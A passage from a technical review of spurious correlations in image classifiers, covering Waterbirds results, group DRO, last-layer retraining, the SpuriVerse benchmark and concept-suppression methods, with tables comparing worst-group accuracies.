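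| Standard training on Waterbirds | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, 300 passes | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Usual penalty, one pass | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

Both changes reduced memorisation. In the worst group, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 40 points to 14 with the penalty and to less than one with early stopping. The gap shrank because training accuracy fell sharply. Test accuracy also fell.

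With the strong penalty, the network can no longer fit every training image, so minimising the loss determines which ones it gets wrong. It correctly classifies 20 of the 56 training waterbirds on land, which is the 35.7% in the table. The other 36 are under 1% of the training set and barely affect the average loss, whereas fitting them would require larger weights and so increase the penalty.

Early stopping instead limits how long the model trains. One pass through the training data in batches of 128 updates the weights 38 times. An average batch holds 93 landbirds on land, 28 waterbirds on water, five landbirds on water and one or two waterbirds on land, so nearly all of the change in the weights comes from images in which the background predicts the correct label.

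Class imbalance can't be the main cause of the 6.7% accuracy on waterbirds over land, although landbirds are 77% of the training images and a half-trained network might predict "landbird" too often as a result. Even if every landbird were classified correctly, an average of 93.8% would require at least 77% accuracy on waterbirds over water. The network therefore recognised most waterbirds over water but almost none in front of trees.

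Liu and colleagues based a method on this weakness. They trained a first network with the same strong penalty for 60 passes and listed the training images it still misclassified. The list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). They then trained a second network with every listed image repeated 100 times. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, even though it was trained without group labels for the training images.

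Going by the rates that Liu and colleagues report, about half of the images on the list were waterbirds over water, which the first network misclassified even though the background matched the bird. Removing those images from the list lowered the second network's worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Waterbirds is therefore difficult partly because waterbirds are the less common label, regardless of background.

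On CelebA, the penalty lowered standard training's worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%, and stopping early lowered it to 25.0%. On MultiNLI, stopping early made no real difference (66.0%, against 65.7% without it).

### Group DRO step by step

The method that Sagawa and colleagues were advocating changes what training minimises. Its name is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Write L(g) for the average loss on the training images of group g. Where standard training minimises the average of the four group losses, weighted by group size, group DRO minimises the largest of them:

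min over θ of [ max over g of L(g) ]

A maximum is awkward to train on, because the worst group can change from one update to the next. An equivalent form replaces it with weights q(g) that are never negative and add up to 1:

min over θ of [ max over q of Σ q(g) · L(g) ]

The two agree because the largest possible weighted average of four numbers puts all the weight on the biggest one. In this form the weights can move gradually while the network trains. Each step goes as follows:

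1. Pick one of the four groups, each with the same probability, and draw a training image from it.
2. Compute the network's loss on that image and multiply the group's weight q(g) by e^(η · loss), where η is a small constant such as 0.01.
3. Rescale the four weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the image, with the size of the adjustment multiplied by q(g).

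Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, the loss on waterbirds on land stays at 2.0 and the other three losses stay at 0.1. After 100 draws from each group, the weight on waterbirds on land has grown by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the others by a factor of about 1.1. Rescaling gives 0.69 for waterbirds on land and 0.10 for each of the rest. In practice, the loss on waterbirds on land falls as the network learns to classify them, and their weight stops growing. Group size doesn't affect the weights, since every group is equally likely to be drawn in the first step.

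Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of the algorithm, which moved straight to the worst group at each step, was unstable. They prove that with their version, the gap between the worst-group loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof supports the algorithm's design more than it predicts results on Waterbirds. The algorithm's running time is within 5% of ordinary training.

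#### Why group DRO needs the penalty

A network that fits every training image has a loss near zero in all four groups. Its average loss and largest group loss are then both as low as they can go, so group DRO's objective of minimizing the largest group loss leaves nothing to improve. With the usual penalty and long training, group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA, the same as standard training, and 66.4% on MultiNLI, less than a point better.

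Sagawa and colleagues report 76.9% for group DRO and 60.0% for standard training on Waterbirds, although they describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting. The gap is large for two networks that both fit the training set perfectly. Training on two objectives that share a minimum can still produce different networks, and the weights in group DRO affect the early updates, when the losses are still far from zero.

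The choice of training objective matters when the network can't fit all the training data. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for standard training. After a single pass over the data, it was 86.0% for group DRO and 6.7% for standard training. Under group DRO, the network still can't fit every example, but fitting the others at the expense of the 56 waterbirds on land no longer improves the objective.

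#### The adjustment for group size

Even then, small groups carry over worse than large ones. In the group DRO network with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. The team therefore added a term to each group's loss that depends on its number of training images n(g):

min over θ of max over g of [ L(g) + C / √n(g) ]

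C = 2 did best on the validation images. It adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore treats the two groups as equally bad when the loss on waterbirds on land is about 0.23 lower, which allows for the small group's expected drop in performance at test time. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%, because even a small drop in accuracy on landbirds on land has a large effect on the average. With C = 4, the correction was too large and improved results on waterbirds on land at the expense of the large groups.

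All of this requires a group label for every training image, but the labels need not be perfect. In a CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

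### What 91.4% says about the birds

A simpler remedy is *upweighting*, which draws training images from all groups equally often. Waterbirds on land then make up 25% of the draws instead of 1.2%, and the proportions stay fixed throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with the other two methods after tuning each method's penalty and stopping point to maximize worst-group accuracy on the validation images. Average accuracy is in brackets.

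| Worst-group test accuracy | Standard training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

The second and third columns serve here mainly as a reference for standard training. All three Waterbirds networks had the same architecture and the same 4,795 training images. Neither the background rule nor a constant answer could reach 91.4% in all four groups, so the group DRO network must be recognising the birds against either background. The pictures therefore show enough of the bird for this architecture to recognise it, and 56 waterbirds on land are enough examples when training gives them enough weight. Standard training falls 36 points short of a perfect worst-group score, and at least 28 of those points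 can't be due to birds that are hard to make out.

Group DRO's score shows what was possible with these images, but the method used group labels that standard training doesn't get, so the score doesn't show that a practitioner without labels should have matched it. A high score in every group also doesn't prove that the background has stopped influencing the output.

On Waterbirds, the evidence that group DRO beats upweighting is much weaker than the evidence that both beat standard training. The two methods differ by 3.4 points, about two standard errors. Group DRO also had an extra constant to tune, although the team tuned it at only one penalty strength to keep the comparison fair. The difference is clearer on MultiNLI, where group DRO gained 11 points over standard training and upweighting did slightly worse than standard training, apparently because equal weights overemphasised the rare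 group at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses some fixed set of weights always matches group DRO. They also construct a non-convex example with two data points in which group DRO has a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting has a worst loss of 1.0.

### Why the baselines differ

Anyone who reads a few papers on Waterbirds will find several different numbers for standard training with the same network on the same images.

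| Standard training, ResNet50 | How the researchers trained and chose the network | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, fixed settings | 300 passes, batches of 128 | 60.0% |
| 2020, tuned | best worst-group validation accuracy | 63.7% |
| 2021 | batches of 64, best worst-group validation accuracy | 72.6% |
| June 2026 | random crops and flips, best ordinary validation accuracy | 74.9% |
| October 2026 | 18,700 updates in batches of 256 | 80.1% |

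The first two figures come from the same laboratory but differ in tuning. For the 63.7%, Sagawa and colleagues tried three penalty strengths and kept the network from whichever training pass had the highest accuracy on its worst validation group. This tuning produced a modest gain of four points.

Liu and colleagues produced the 72.6% with code from the 2020 project. They searched the same three combinations of learning rate and penalty and chose the settings that had produced the 60.0%. They changed the batch size from 128 to 64 and, as in the tuned 2020 version, chose the stopping point by accuracy on the worst validation group. Chance may account for part of the remaining difference. Given the 3.3-point spread that Roder and Schweighofer found between runs, a nine-point difference between two single runs would not be unusual.

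Accuracies for all four groups show something that the worst-group figure hides.

| Group | 2020 network (60.0%) | 2021 network (72.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 60% | 72.6% |
| Landbird on water | 79% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| All birds on the wrong background | 75% | 73% |

The 2021 network was more accurate than its predecessor on both groups of waterbirds and less accurate on both groups of landbirds, as happens when a classifier outputs "waterbird" slightly more readily. It made slightly more mistakes over all 2,897 test images with a mismatched background. Most of its 12.6-point advantage therefore comes from a more even split of errors between the two rare groups, which selection by worst-group accuracy favors. The advantage is not good evidence that the background had less effect.

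The June 2026 network did improve in this respect. Roder and Schweighofer report 93.6% plain accuracy over the test images, while the two older networks' results work out to about 87% and 86%. The new network therefore made about 370 mistakes, of which about 160 were waterbirds on land. Even if all the others were landbirds on water, accuracy in that group would be above 90%, compared with 79% and 73% for the older networks. The random crops and flips are a plausible reason, since the earlier teams trained on unaltered images. But when Roder and Schweighofer also blended images together and shifted their colours, plain accuracy dropped to 87.4% and worst-group accuracy stayed about the same, at 74.3%.

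They chose their networks by ordinary validation accuracy to avoid using information about the background. On Waterbirds this only partly works, because a network that follows the background does badly on the evenly split validation set. The same network would score much higher on a validation set with the training mix.

The effect of model selection is clearest in methods that try to fix the problem. Liu and colleagues' method reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy when they tuned it for worst-group validation accuracy, but only 62.5%, no better than some baselines, when they tuned it for average validation accuracy. The same change lowered a competing method, Learning from Failure, from 78.0% to 44.1%. Results for Group DRO also vary between papers. Roder and Schweighofer got 82.2%, seven points above standard training, compared with 91.4% and a 28-point lead in the 2020 paper.

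### Results from 2026

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) planned to use the Waterbirds correlation for one measurement in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, which compares the concepts inside several large pretrained image models. Models usually pick up this correlation, but three of these did not seem to: DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images; SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and a vision transformer (ViT). The team dropped the measurement as too noisy and offered no explanation.

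A few months later, *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) used Waterbirds to study how to choose a small training set from a larger one, and the correlation was still as harmful as before. The paper's ResNet50 reached 80.1% accuracy in the worst group when trained on all the training images, and between 22.6% and 68.6% when trained on a tenth of them, depending on the selection method.

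The two reports do not necessarily conflict, because their models, training methods and data all differ. Other results from the same year help separate the effects of these three differences.

#### The model

Better pretraining appears to help. Roder and Schweighofer tested automatic feature reweighting, which trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer with extra weight on the images it got wrong. With a ResNet50, the method's worst-group accuracy was 78.6%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 88.9% for the same method with a version of CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned web images. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the ten-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of changing the model.

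Changing the architecture alone seems to help less. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) tested a small vision transformer on Waterbirds, and the model's lowest group accuracy was 81.6%, close to the best figure for a ResNet50. A modified attention mechanism, meant to focus on the main object, improved accuracy on both rare groups.

#### The way of training

CLIP can also classify images without any training on Waterbirds. It compares the picture with the names of the two classes and picks the closer one. When Roder and Schweighofer did this with a large CLIP model, worst-group accuracy was 31.5%, far below that of a ResNet50 with standard training. So a CLIP model can do well or badly on the same pictures, depending on how researchers get a label from it.

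The 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set can't explain this failure, since the model never trained on that set. Web photographs mostly show ducks and gulls near water, and the word "water" in "waterbird" may make the model more likely to match that label to any picture with a lake in it. On Spawrious, where the labels are dog breeds, the same model's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog photographs in collections of web photographs and to the lack of a strong link between breed and place.

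They tested two other models in the same way. SAM3, which outlines whatever object a prompt names, reached 38.0% when they took the class with the larger outlined area as its answer. Qwen3-VL, which gives written answers to questions about images, reached 70.6% with an instruction to ignore the background and considerably less without it.

#### The data

For a given network and procedure, results depend most on how many exceptions the training set contains. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 birds on the wrong background, standard training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, and group DRO from 82.2% to 27.6%. Their own method reached 92.2% without those images. They marked where the bird was in 287 training images, which took one person a little over four hours, and trained a small network to find the birds in the rest. They then pasted the birds onto other backgrounds to restore the missing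 combinations.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of images with the wrong background in smaller steps. With a random tenth of the training set, 479 images of which about 19 had the wrong background, worst-group accuracy was 52.3%. Their own selection method favours images with visual features that are still scarce in the chosen set. It doesn't use the group labels, yet 18.8% of the images it chose, about 90, had the wrong background, and worst-group accuracy was 68.6%.

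The group mix accounts for most of that gain. When the team kept the number of images from each group but picked the images at random, they got 63.7%. The choice of images within the groups also mattered. With the same group sizes, difficult images gave 52.2% and easy ones 64.0%. This fits the memorisation account above if difficult images are the ones a network has to learn one by one, but the experiment did not test that.

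These accuracies are still noisy after averaging over three runs. One of the older selection methods scored 79.4% with half of the training set and 69.1% with 70% of it. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Long training doesn't seem to explain why the older baselines are low. Zhang and colleagues trained their network for 18,700 updates, or roughly 1,000 passes through the full training set. That is over three times as many passes as in 2020, yet their network did 20 points better in its worst group.

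The result from Dhimoila and colleagues is therefore believable for models with rich pretraining, particularly if the classifier only has to identify the bird from features the model has already learned. Even an ordinary ResNet50 reaches about 90% worst-group accuracy when only its last layer is retrained on balanced data. But newer models can still rely on the correlation, as the CLIP figures show.

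### SpuriVerse and cues that nobody planted

The researchers who built Waterbirds know its spurious correlation because they put it there. A model trained on billions of web images may absorb many others, and no one has a list of them. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such correlations in vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. They started with the models' mistakes and worked backwards to look for the correlations behind them.

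OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. The team then asked GPT-4o which of these errors might come from a misleading cue. It flagged 1,717, and human annotators accepted 194 of those. In one typical case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. In another, someone is walking with ski poles and the model answers that they are skiing.

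For each case, an image generator then drew ten scenes with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cues, each with the original question and the ten generated images that contain it.

They tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

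| Questions | Lowest of the 15 models | Highest of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| The 124 original questions | 15.3% | 37.9% |
| Generated images with the cue | 23.4% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary questions from the same benchmarks | 64.0% | 85.5% |

Every model scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original questions. The best model's shortfall may be due to sampling error, since the standard error with 124 questions is over four points.

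This result is partly due to selection. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on questions the team had picked because GPT-4o got them wrong. The generated images were also filtered, but 12 of the 15 models had no role in the filtering and still did badly. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 50.0% on these images and 85.5% on ordinary questions. But the two sets of questions are not matched for difficulty, so the 35.5-point gap doesn't isolate the cue's effect.

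The benchmark is strong evidence that natural cues of this kind exist and that different models are misled by the same ones. It provides little evidence of how common they are, because its 124 cases are the 0.2% of almost 56,000 questions that passed a very strict selection. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the models in use at the end of 2026.

The models did somewhat better when Yang and colleagues warned them that the image might contain misleading features and asked them to describe those features before answering. On the original questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and a small Qwen model's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score to 25.0% and did not change the Qwen model's.

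Further training had a much larger effect. Training the same Qwen model on generated images for some of the cues raised its accuracy on about 25 original questions with other cues from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. A Llama model showed the same pattern, reaching 80.0% on the unseen cues and falling from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues take the gain to mean that the models learned a general skill of looking past a dominant cue, and the loss to mean that they had relied on such cues for some of their ordinary performance. But the models could instead have learned to avoid whatever the picture most obviously suggests, because the cue points to a wrong answer in every training image. That rule would also work on new cues of the same kind, but it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.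 As with 100% Waterbirds, two different rules fit the training data equally well.

Including ordinary questions in the training set penalises a model that always rejects the obvious answer. With these questions mixed in, the Qwen model scored 74.5% on ordinary questions and 64.8% on the unseen cues. It lost some of its earlier gain, which would be expected if part of that gain came from always rejecting the obvious answer, but it remained almost 30 points above its starting score.

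## Information a network holds and information its output uses

A classifier may label a gull in a forest "landbird" because nothing in its activations separates the gull from a sparrow. Or the activations may separate the two well enough, but the last layer gives more weight to the trees. Worst-group accuracy does not distinguish the two cases, because the label is wrong in both.

In the first case, the network does not *hold* the information. A network holds information if a simple probe can recover it from the network's activations. The probe has to be simple because a complex enough one could detect the bird from the pixels alone, without any help from the network. The second case concerns the information the network's output *uses*, which is the information that affects the label.

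### Refitting the last layer

Most image classifiers have a convenient place to separate the two cases. Every layer except the last helps to turn the picture into a list of activations, 2,048 of them in a ResNet50. For two classes, the last layer is a linear score like the one in the earlier examples, computed from these activations:

s = c + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈

where the h's are the activations and the w's are the weights. If the activations carry information about both the bird and the background, the weights determine which one prevails.

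Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the weights and nothing else:

1. Train a ResNet50 on Waterbirds in the standard way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and throw the last layer away.
3. Draw 133 images from each of the four groups in the validation set, 532 in all, and record the frozen network's activations for them.
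4. Fit a new last layer to these activations by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the weights.
6. Measure worst-group accuracy on the test set again.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, reweighted to match the training set's mix of groups, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue under that mix.

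The recovery shows that the information was already there, because the new layer can only compute weighted sums of the frozen layers' activations. If those activations did not differ systematically between gulls in forests and sparrows in forests, no choice of weights could separate new pictures of them. The 532 balanced validation images were too few to teach the network to recognise birds from pixels. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all the layers from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. But the images were enough to find good weights for activations that already described birds.

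A ResNet50 without any pretraining, by contrast, held little information about the birds that a last layer could use. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.9%, and refitting its last layer raised this to 53.9%, close to the 50% that tossing a coin would get in every group. The 4,795 training images were probably too few to learn from. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many, refitting raised the worst-group accuracy of a network without pretraining from 39.8% to 85.0%.

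Rare groups must be present when the last layer is refitted, but they can be absent from the original training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without any of the 240 birds on the wrong background, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%. Fitting a new last layer to balanced images raised it to 89.9%. The method fails if the refit also lacks images from the rare groups, which is why *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* leaves it out of its comparison on 100% Waterbirds.

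Earlier work had reported gains from refitting a network's last layer even on data as skewed as the training set, which would be hard to explain if balance were what mattered. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that images not used in training help because the network's activations for them have not yet bunched together by class, but their measurements did not support this. They also varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the refit, while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting gave a clear improvement only when its data were better balanced than the training data. One of the earlier gains on Waterbirds occurred because the refit used part of the validation set, which has an even split of backgrounds.

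### Where the information came from

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the refit to measure and compare the information that different training methods leave in the activations.

| Training method | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
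| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO's lead of almost 22 points over standard training disappears once the last layer of each network is refitted. Its advantage on Waterbirds therefore comes from how its last layer weights the activations, which describe the birds no better than those from standard training.

The original worst-group score is also a poor guide to how much information a network holds. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks of different designs on Waterbirds, and many had a worst-group accuracy of around 20% despite differing in average accuracy. After the refit, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy. Networks that did better on ordinary images generally held more information about the bird, whether or not their original output had used it.

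For Waterbirds, it is mostly unproven that standard training teaches networks about birds despite the correlation, because they already have this information from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on Waterbirds, fitted a last layer to balanced images, and got 88.2%. Training the other layers on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. With ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose categories include many of the Waterbirds species, the two figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features, which seems right.

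Tasks without pretraining provide better evidence that networks can learn the intended feature from skewed training data. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a small network was trained to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each with its own colour in every training image. Its worst-group accuracy was 0%, so it seemed to have learned only colour. Refitting the last layer raised this accuracy to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on digits whose colours were unrelated to their class.

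Even then, some of the information that can be read from a network may be a by-product. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network only to tell 0 from 1, then refitted its last layer to tell 7 from 9. Accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 61.4% for telling cars from trucks. Strokes and curves that help distinguish one pair of digits evidently help with another, so a network can hold a distinction that its training never required.

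### The balanced reference

The refitted last layer can serve as a yardstick for the original one. A *balanced reference* is the same classifier head or decoder trained on data in which label and attribute are uncorrelated. (A decoder, in this sense, is any trained tool that reads a concept out of activations.) Its accuracy shows what could have been read, and so divides the original classifier's shortfall into two parts. For Kirichenko and colleagues' network:

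100 − 74.9 = (92.9 − 74.9) + (100 − 92.9) = 18.0 + 7.1

About 18 of the 25 missing points come from weights that favour the background. The other seven come from cases the balanced reference also gets wrong, perhaps because the bird is hard to make out or because a weighted sum is too simple to identify it. For the network without pretraining, the same calculation gives 47 points for the weights and 46 for cases the reference gets wrong. The 47 points overstate the refit's benefit, since guessing alone would have supplied most of them.

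Such a comparison proves more when the two classifiers are more alike. The original and refitted layers above also differ in their penalty and in the number of images they were fitted to. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, compare a more closely matched pair. They froze an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50 and fitted a linear classifier, without a penalty, to its activations for the standard training images. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2%. They also fitted the same kind of classifier to four fifths of the evenly split test set, roughly as many images, and scored it on the remaining fifth. Worst-group accuracy over the five possible splits was 82.9%. The difference of about 23 points is therefore mainly due to the correlation in the training images.

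Their 82.9% is lower than the 88.2% that Izmailov and colleagues got from a ResNet50 with the same kind of pretraining, probably because the test set, though balanced by background, has 3.5 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, whereas Izmailov and colleagues used four groups of equal size. They also used a penalty, which helps when there are thousands of activations and few images. A balanced reference therefore sets a lower limit on the information a network holds, because a better method of reading the activations might find more.

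### Bird and background in the same activations

If some of the 2,048 activations described only the bird and the rest only the background, deleting the rest would remove the background information. Darbinyan and colleagues tested this approach by marking the outline of the bird in every training image and estimating how strongly each activation depended on pixels inside and outside the outline. A classifier that used only the 100 activations most dependent on the bird reached 67.7%, up from 60.2% but still 15 points below the balanced reference. With DINOv2, keeping only the most bird-dependent activations made the results worse.

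Darbinyan and colleagues attribute this to *entanglement*, meaning that many activations respond to both the bird and the background, so deleting one removes some information about each. In the ResNet50, they partly separated the two by training a linear transformation that mixes the activations into three new sets of numbers, one for predicting the bird, one for predicting the background and one for everything else. A classifier fitted to the first set reached 78.7%, and 81.7% when it used only the 20 directions in which that set varied most. This nearly closes the gap to the reference, but the method requires a background label for every training image and equal sampling from all four groups.

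Refitting a last layer has the same difficulty, because it can only scale a mixed activation as a whole. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* tested for this on Waterbirds and on the skin-lesion pictures described earlier, where coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. Refitting raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% on malignant lesions without a patch, and from 72.9% to 92.6% on waterbirds on land. It also set 96% of the weights to exactly zero for the skin lesions and 65% for Waterbirds.

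Heat maps of single activations in the skin-lesion network suggest that the patch still had an influence after the refit. Some activations that the refit kept with sizeable weights responded to the lesion when there was no patch in the picture, but to the patch when there was one. The refitted classifier was also right on 95.8% of benign lesions with a patch and 77.7% of those without. These are different lesions, so the patch may not account for the whole difference. According to the study, heat maps can mislead, and one medical dataset may not be typical.

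Kirichenko and colleagues' title calls retraining the last layer "sufficient", which is fair if the goal is high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. As with group DRO, though, the background may still affect the output of a model that scores well.

### Changing the information and measuring the output

Refitting the last layer shows that the activations hold information about the bird, and Izmailov and colleagues could read the background from them in the same way. But a property can be readable from the activations without affecting the original classifier's label, because the original last layer may give it no weight. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention, in which researchers change the information, keep the network's weights fixed, and check whether the output changes.

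The easiest way to test what information a network's output uses is to change the image. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained in the standard way and tested them on the usual images, then on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds with the matching background | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
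| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Nothing was refitted here, so the original last layer must already have been using the bird, but the background outweighed it on the usual images. When the task was to name the background, the bird outweighed the background instead. A network trained only on images whose bird and background matched scored 36.1% in its worst group on the usual images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

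Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the two parts:

s(bird on background) ≈ s(bird alone) + s

The simple linear score used earlier to compare withheld groups is thus a reasonable approximation of a real network on Waterbirds. However, grey pictures are an imperfect test because a blank area can resemble one of the two backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues raise this problem for their digit pictures, where a blank half looks more like a 1 than a 0.

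#### Suppressing concepts inside the network

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 change the activations instead. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) splits a network's activations into recurring patterns, or concepts, and subtracts the ones that seem to stand for backgrounds. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a larger set of units. Only a few of these units are active at once, so each tends to stand for one recognisable feature. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses *concept bottleneck models*, which first score an image for a list of concepts that people can understand and then compute the label from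 those scores alone.

| Intervention, with no retraining | Model | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress background concepts (Vitry and colleagues) | ResNet18 | 45.9% | 63.8% |
| Suppress as many random concepts (Vitry and colleagues) | ResNet18 | 45.9% | 43.7% |
| Mute 1% of sparse-autoencoder units (Ahsan and colleagues) | ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Mute 1% of sparse-autoencoder units (Ahsan and colleagues) | AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% |
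| Remove background concepts (Enouen and Galhotra) | PIP-Net | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| Remove background concepts (Enouen and Galhotra) | Post-hoc CBM | 25.8% | 13.9% |

Vitry and colleagues did not give their method background labels. For each misclassified validation image, they calculated how the activations would have to change to reduce the error. They then picked the concepts that this change tended to add when the network had missed a class and remove when it had wrongly predicted one. On average, about four concepts qualified, and the image patches that activated them most showed things like bamboo and waves.

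The comparison with random concepts makes this good evidence that the network's output uses the chosen concepts. Subtracting anything from the activations might help by accident, and overall accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.4% with the chosen concepts and to 84.8% with random ones. But only the chosen concepts improved accuracy on the worst group. The worst-group result for random concepts is noisy, with a standard error of 8.5 points, but the chosen concepts' 18-point gain over the untouched network is about four standard errors.

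Ahsan and colleagues chose which units to mute by correlating each one with the background in a small set of labelled images. They set the top 1% to zero, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the unchanged last layer. With the ResNet50, 25 labelled images per group worked as well as 200. Labelled images of only one kind of bird worked nearly as well, giving accuracies between 81.8% and 83.9%. This makes sense if the units respond to the background regardless of the bird. The test set had only 100 images per group, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about four percentage points. They also did not compare these units with randomly chosen ones, so the link to the background is less certain than in Vitry and colleagues' experiment.

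For AlexNet, an older and weaker network, refitting the last layer reached between 56% and 58%, while muting units using the same labelled images reached between 41% and 51%. The network therefore held more information about the bird than its output used after muting. Either other units still carried some information about the background, or the muted units also carried some information about the bird. Vitry and colleagues mention the second possibility as a limit of their method.

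#### Why removing a concept can backfire

In Enouen and Halhotra's study, six people went through each model's concepts and removed those that had nothing to do with the bird. This slightly helped PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical image patches. In Post-hoc CBM, which uses CLIP to score an image for phrases such as "gull-like body" or "harbor", worst-group accuracy fell by almost half, with large differences between sessions. It fell to 2.5% when a language model chose which concepts to remove.

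Such a fall can happen even when the background mattered to the output and the model held information about the bird. For example, the linear score for the "both" rule from earlier has an offset of −3 and weights of 2 for a waterbird and 2 for water. Without the background term, a waterbird scores −3 + 2 = −1 wherever it is. Every picture then gets the label "landbird", although the bird still moves the score by two points. Changing the offset to −1 would label all four groups correctly. Enouen and Galhotra suggest another reason, which may also apply: Post-hoc CBM has only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and may have made too little use of the helpful ones while the background was available.

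Both explanations are reasons to retrain after the removal, but the training data still contain the correlation. Ordinary retraining brought Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy to 33.2%, and the model's most important concepts then included "water" and "bamboo" in place of the background concepts that the users had deleted. Enouen and Galhotra's method uses the deleted concepts' scores to estimate the background of each training image. It then gives more weight to images that go against the correlation and blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into the others. Worst-group accuracy rose to 79.4% for PIP-Net and 51.9% for Post-hoc CBM. The Post-hoc CBM result varied by 16 points between sessions, and reweighting alone did about as well, at 55.6%.

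## What a low worst-group score proves

In the 2020 experiments, a standard classifier recognised only 60% of the waterbirds on land. The usual conclusion is that it relies on the background and shouldn't. *Reliance* is the degree to which a model's output changes with the attribute while the label stays the same. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. The groups differ only in the attribute.
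2. The model does worse in the groups that go against the correlation.
3. So the model relies on the attribute.
4. That reliance is an error.

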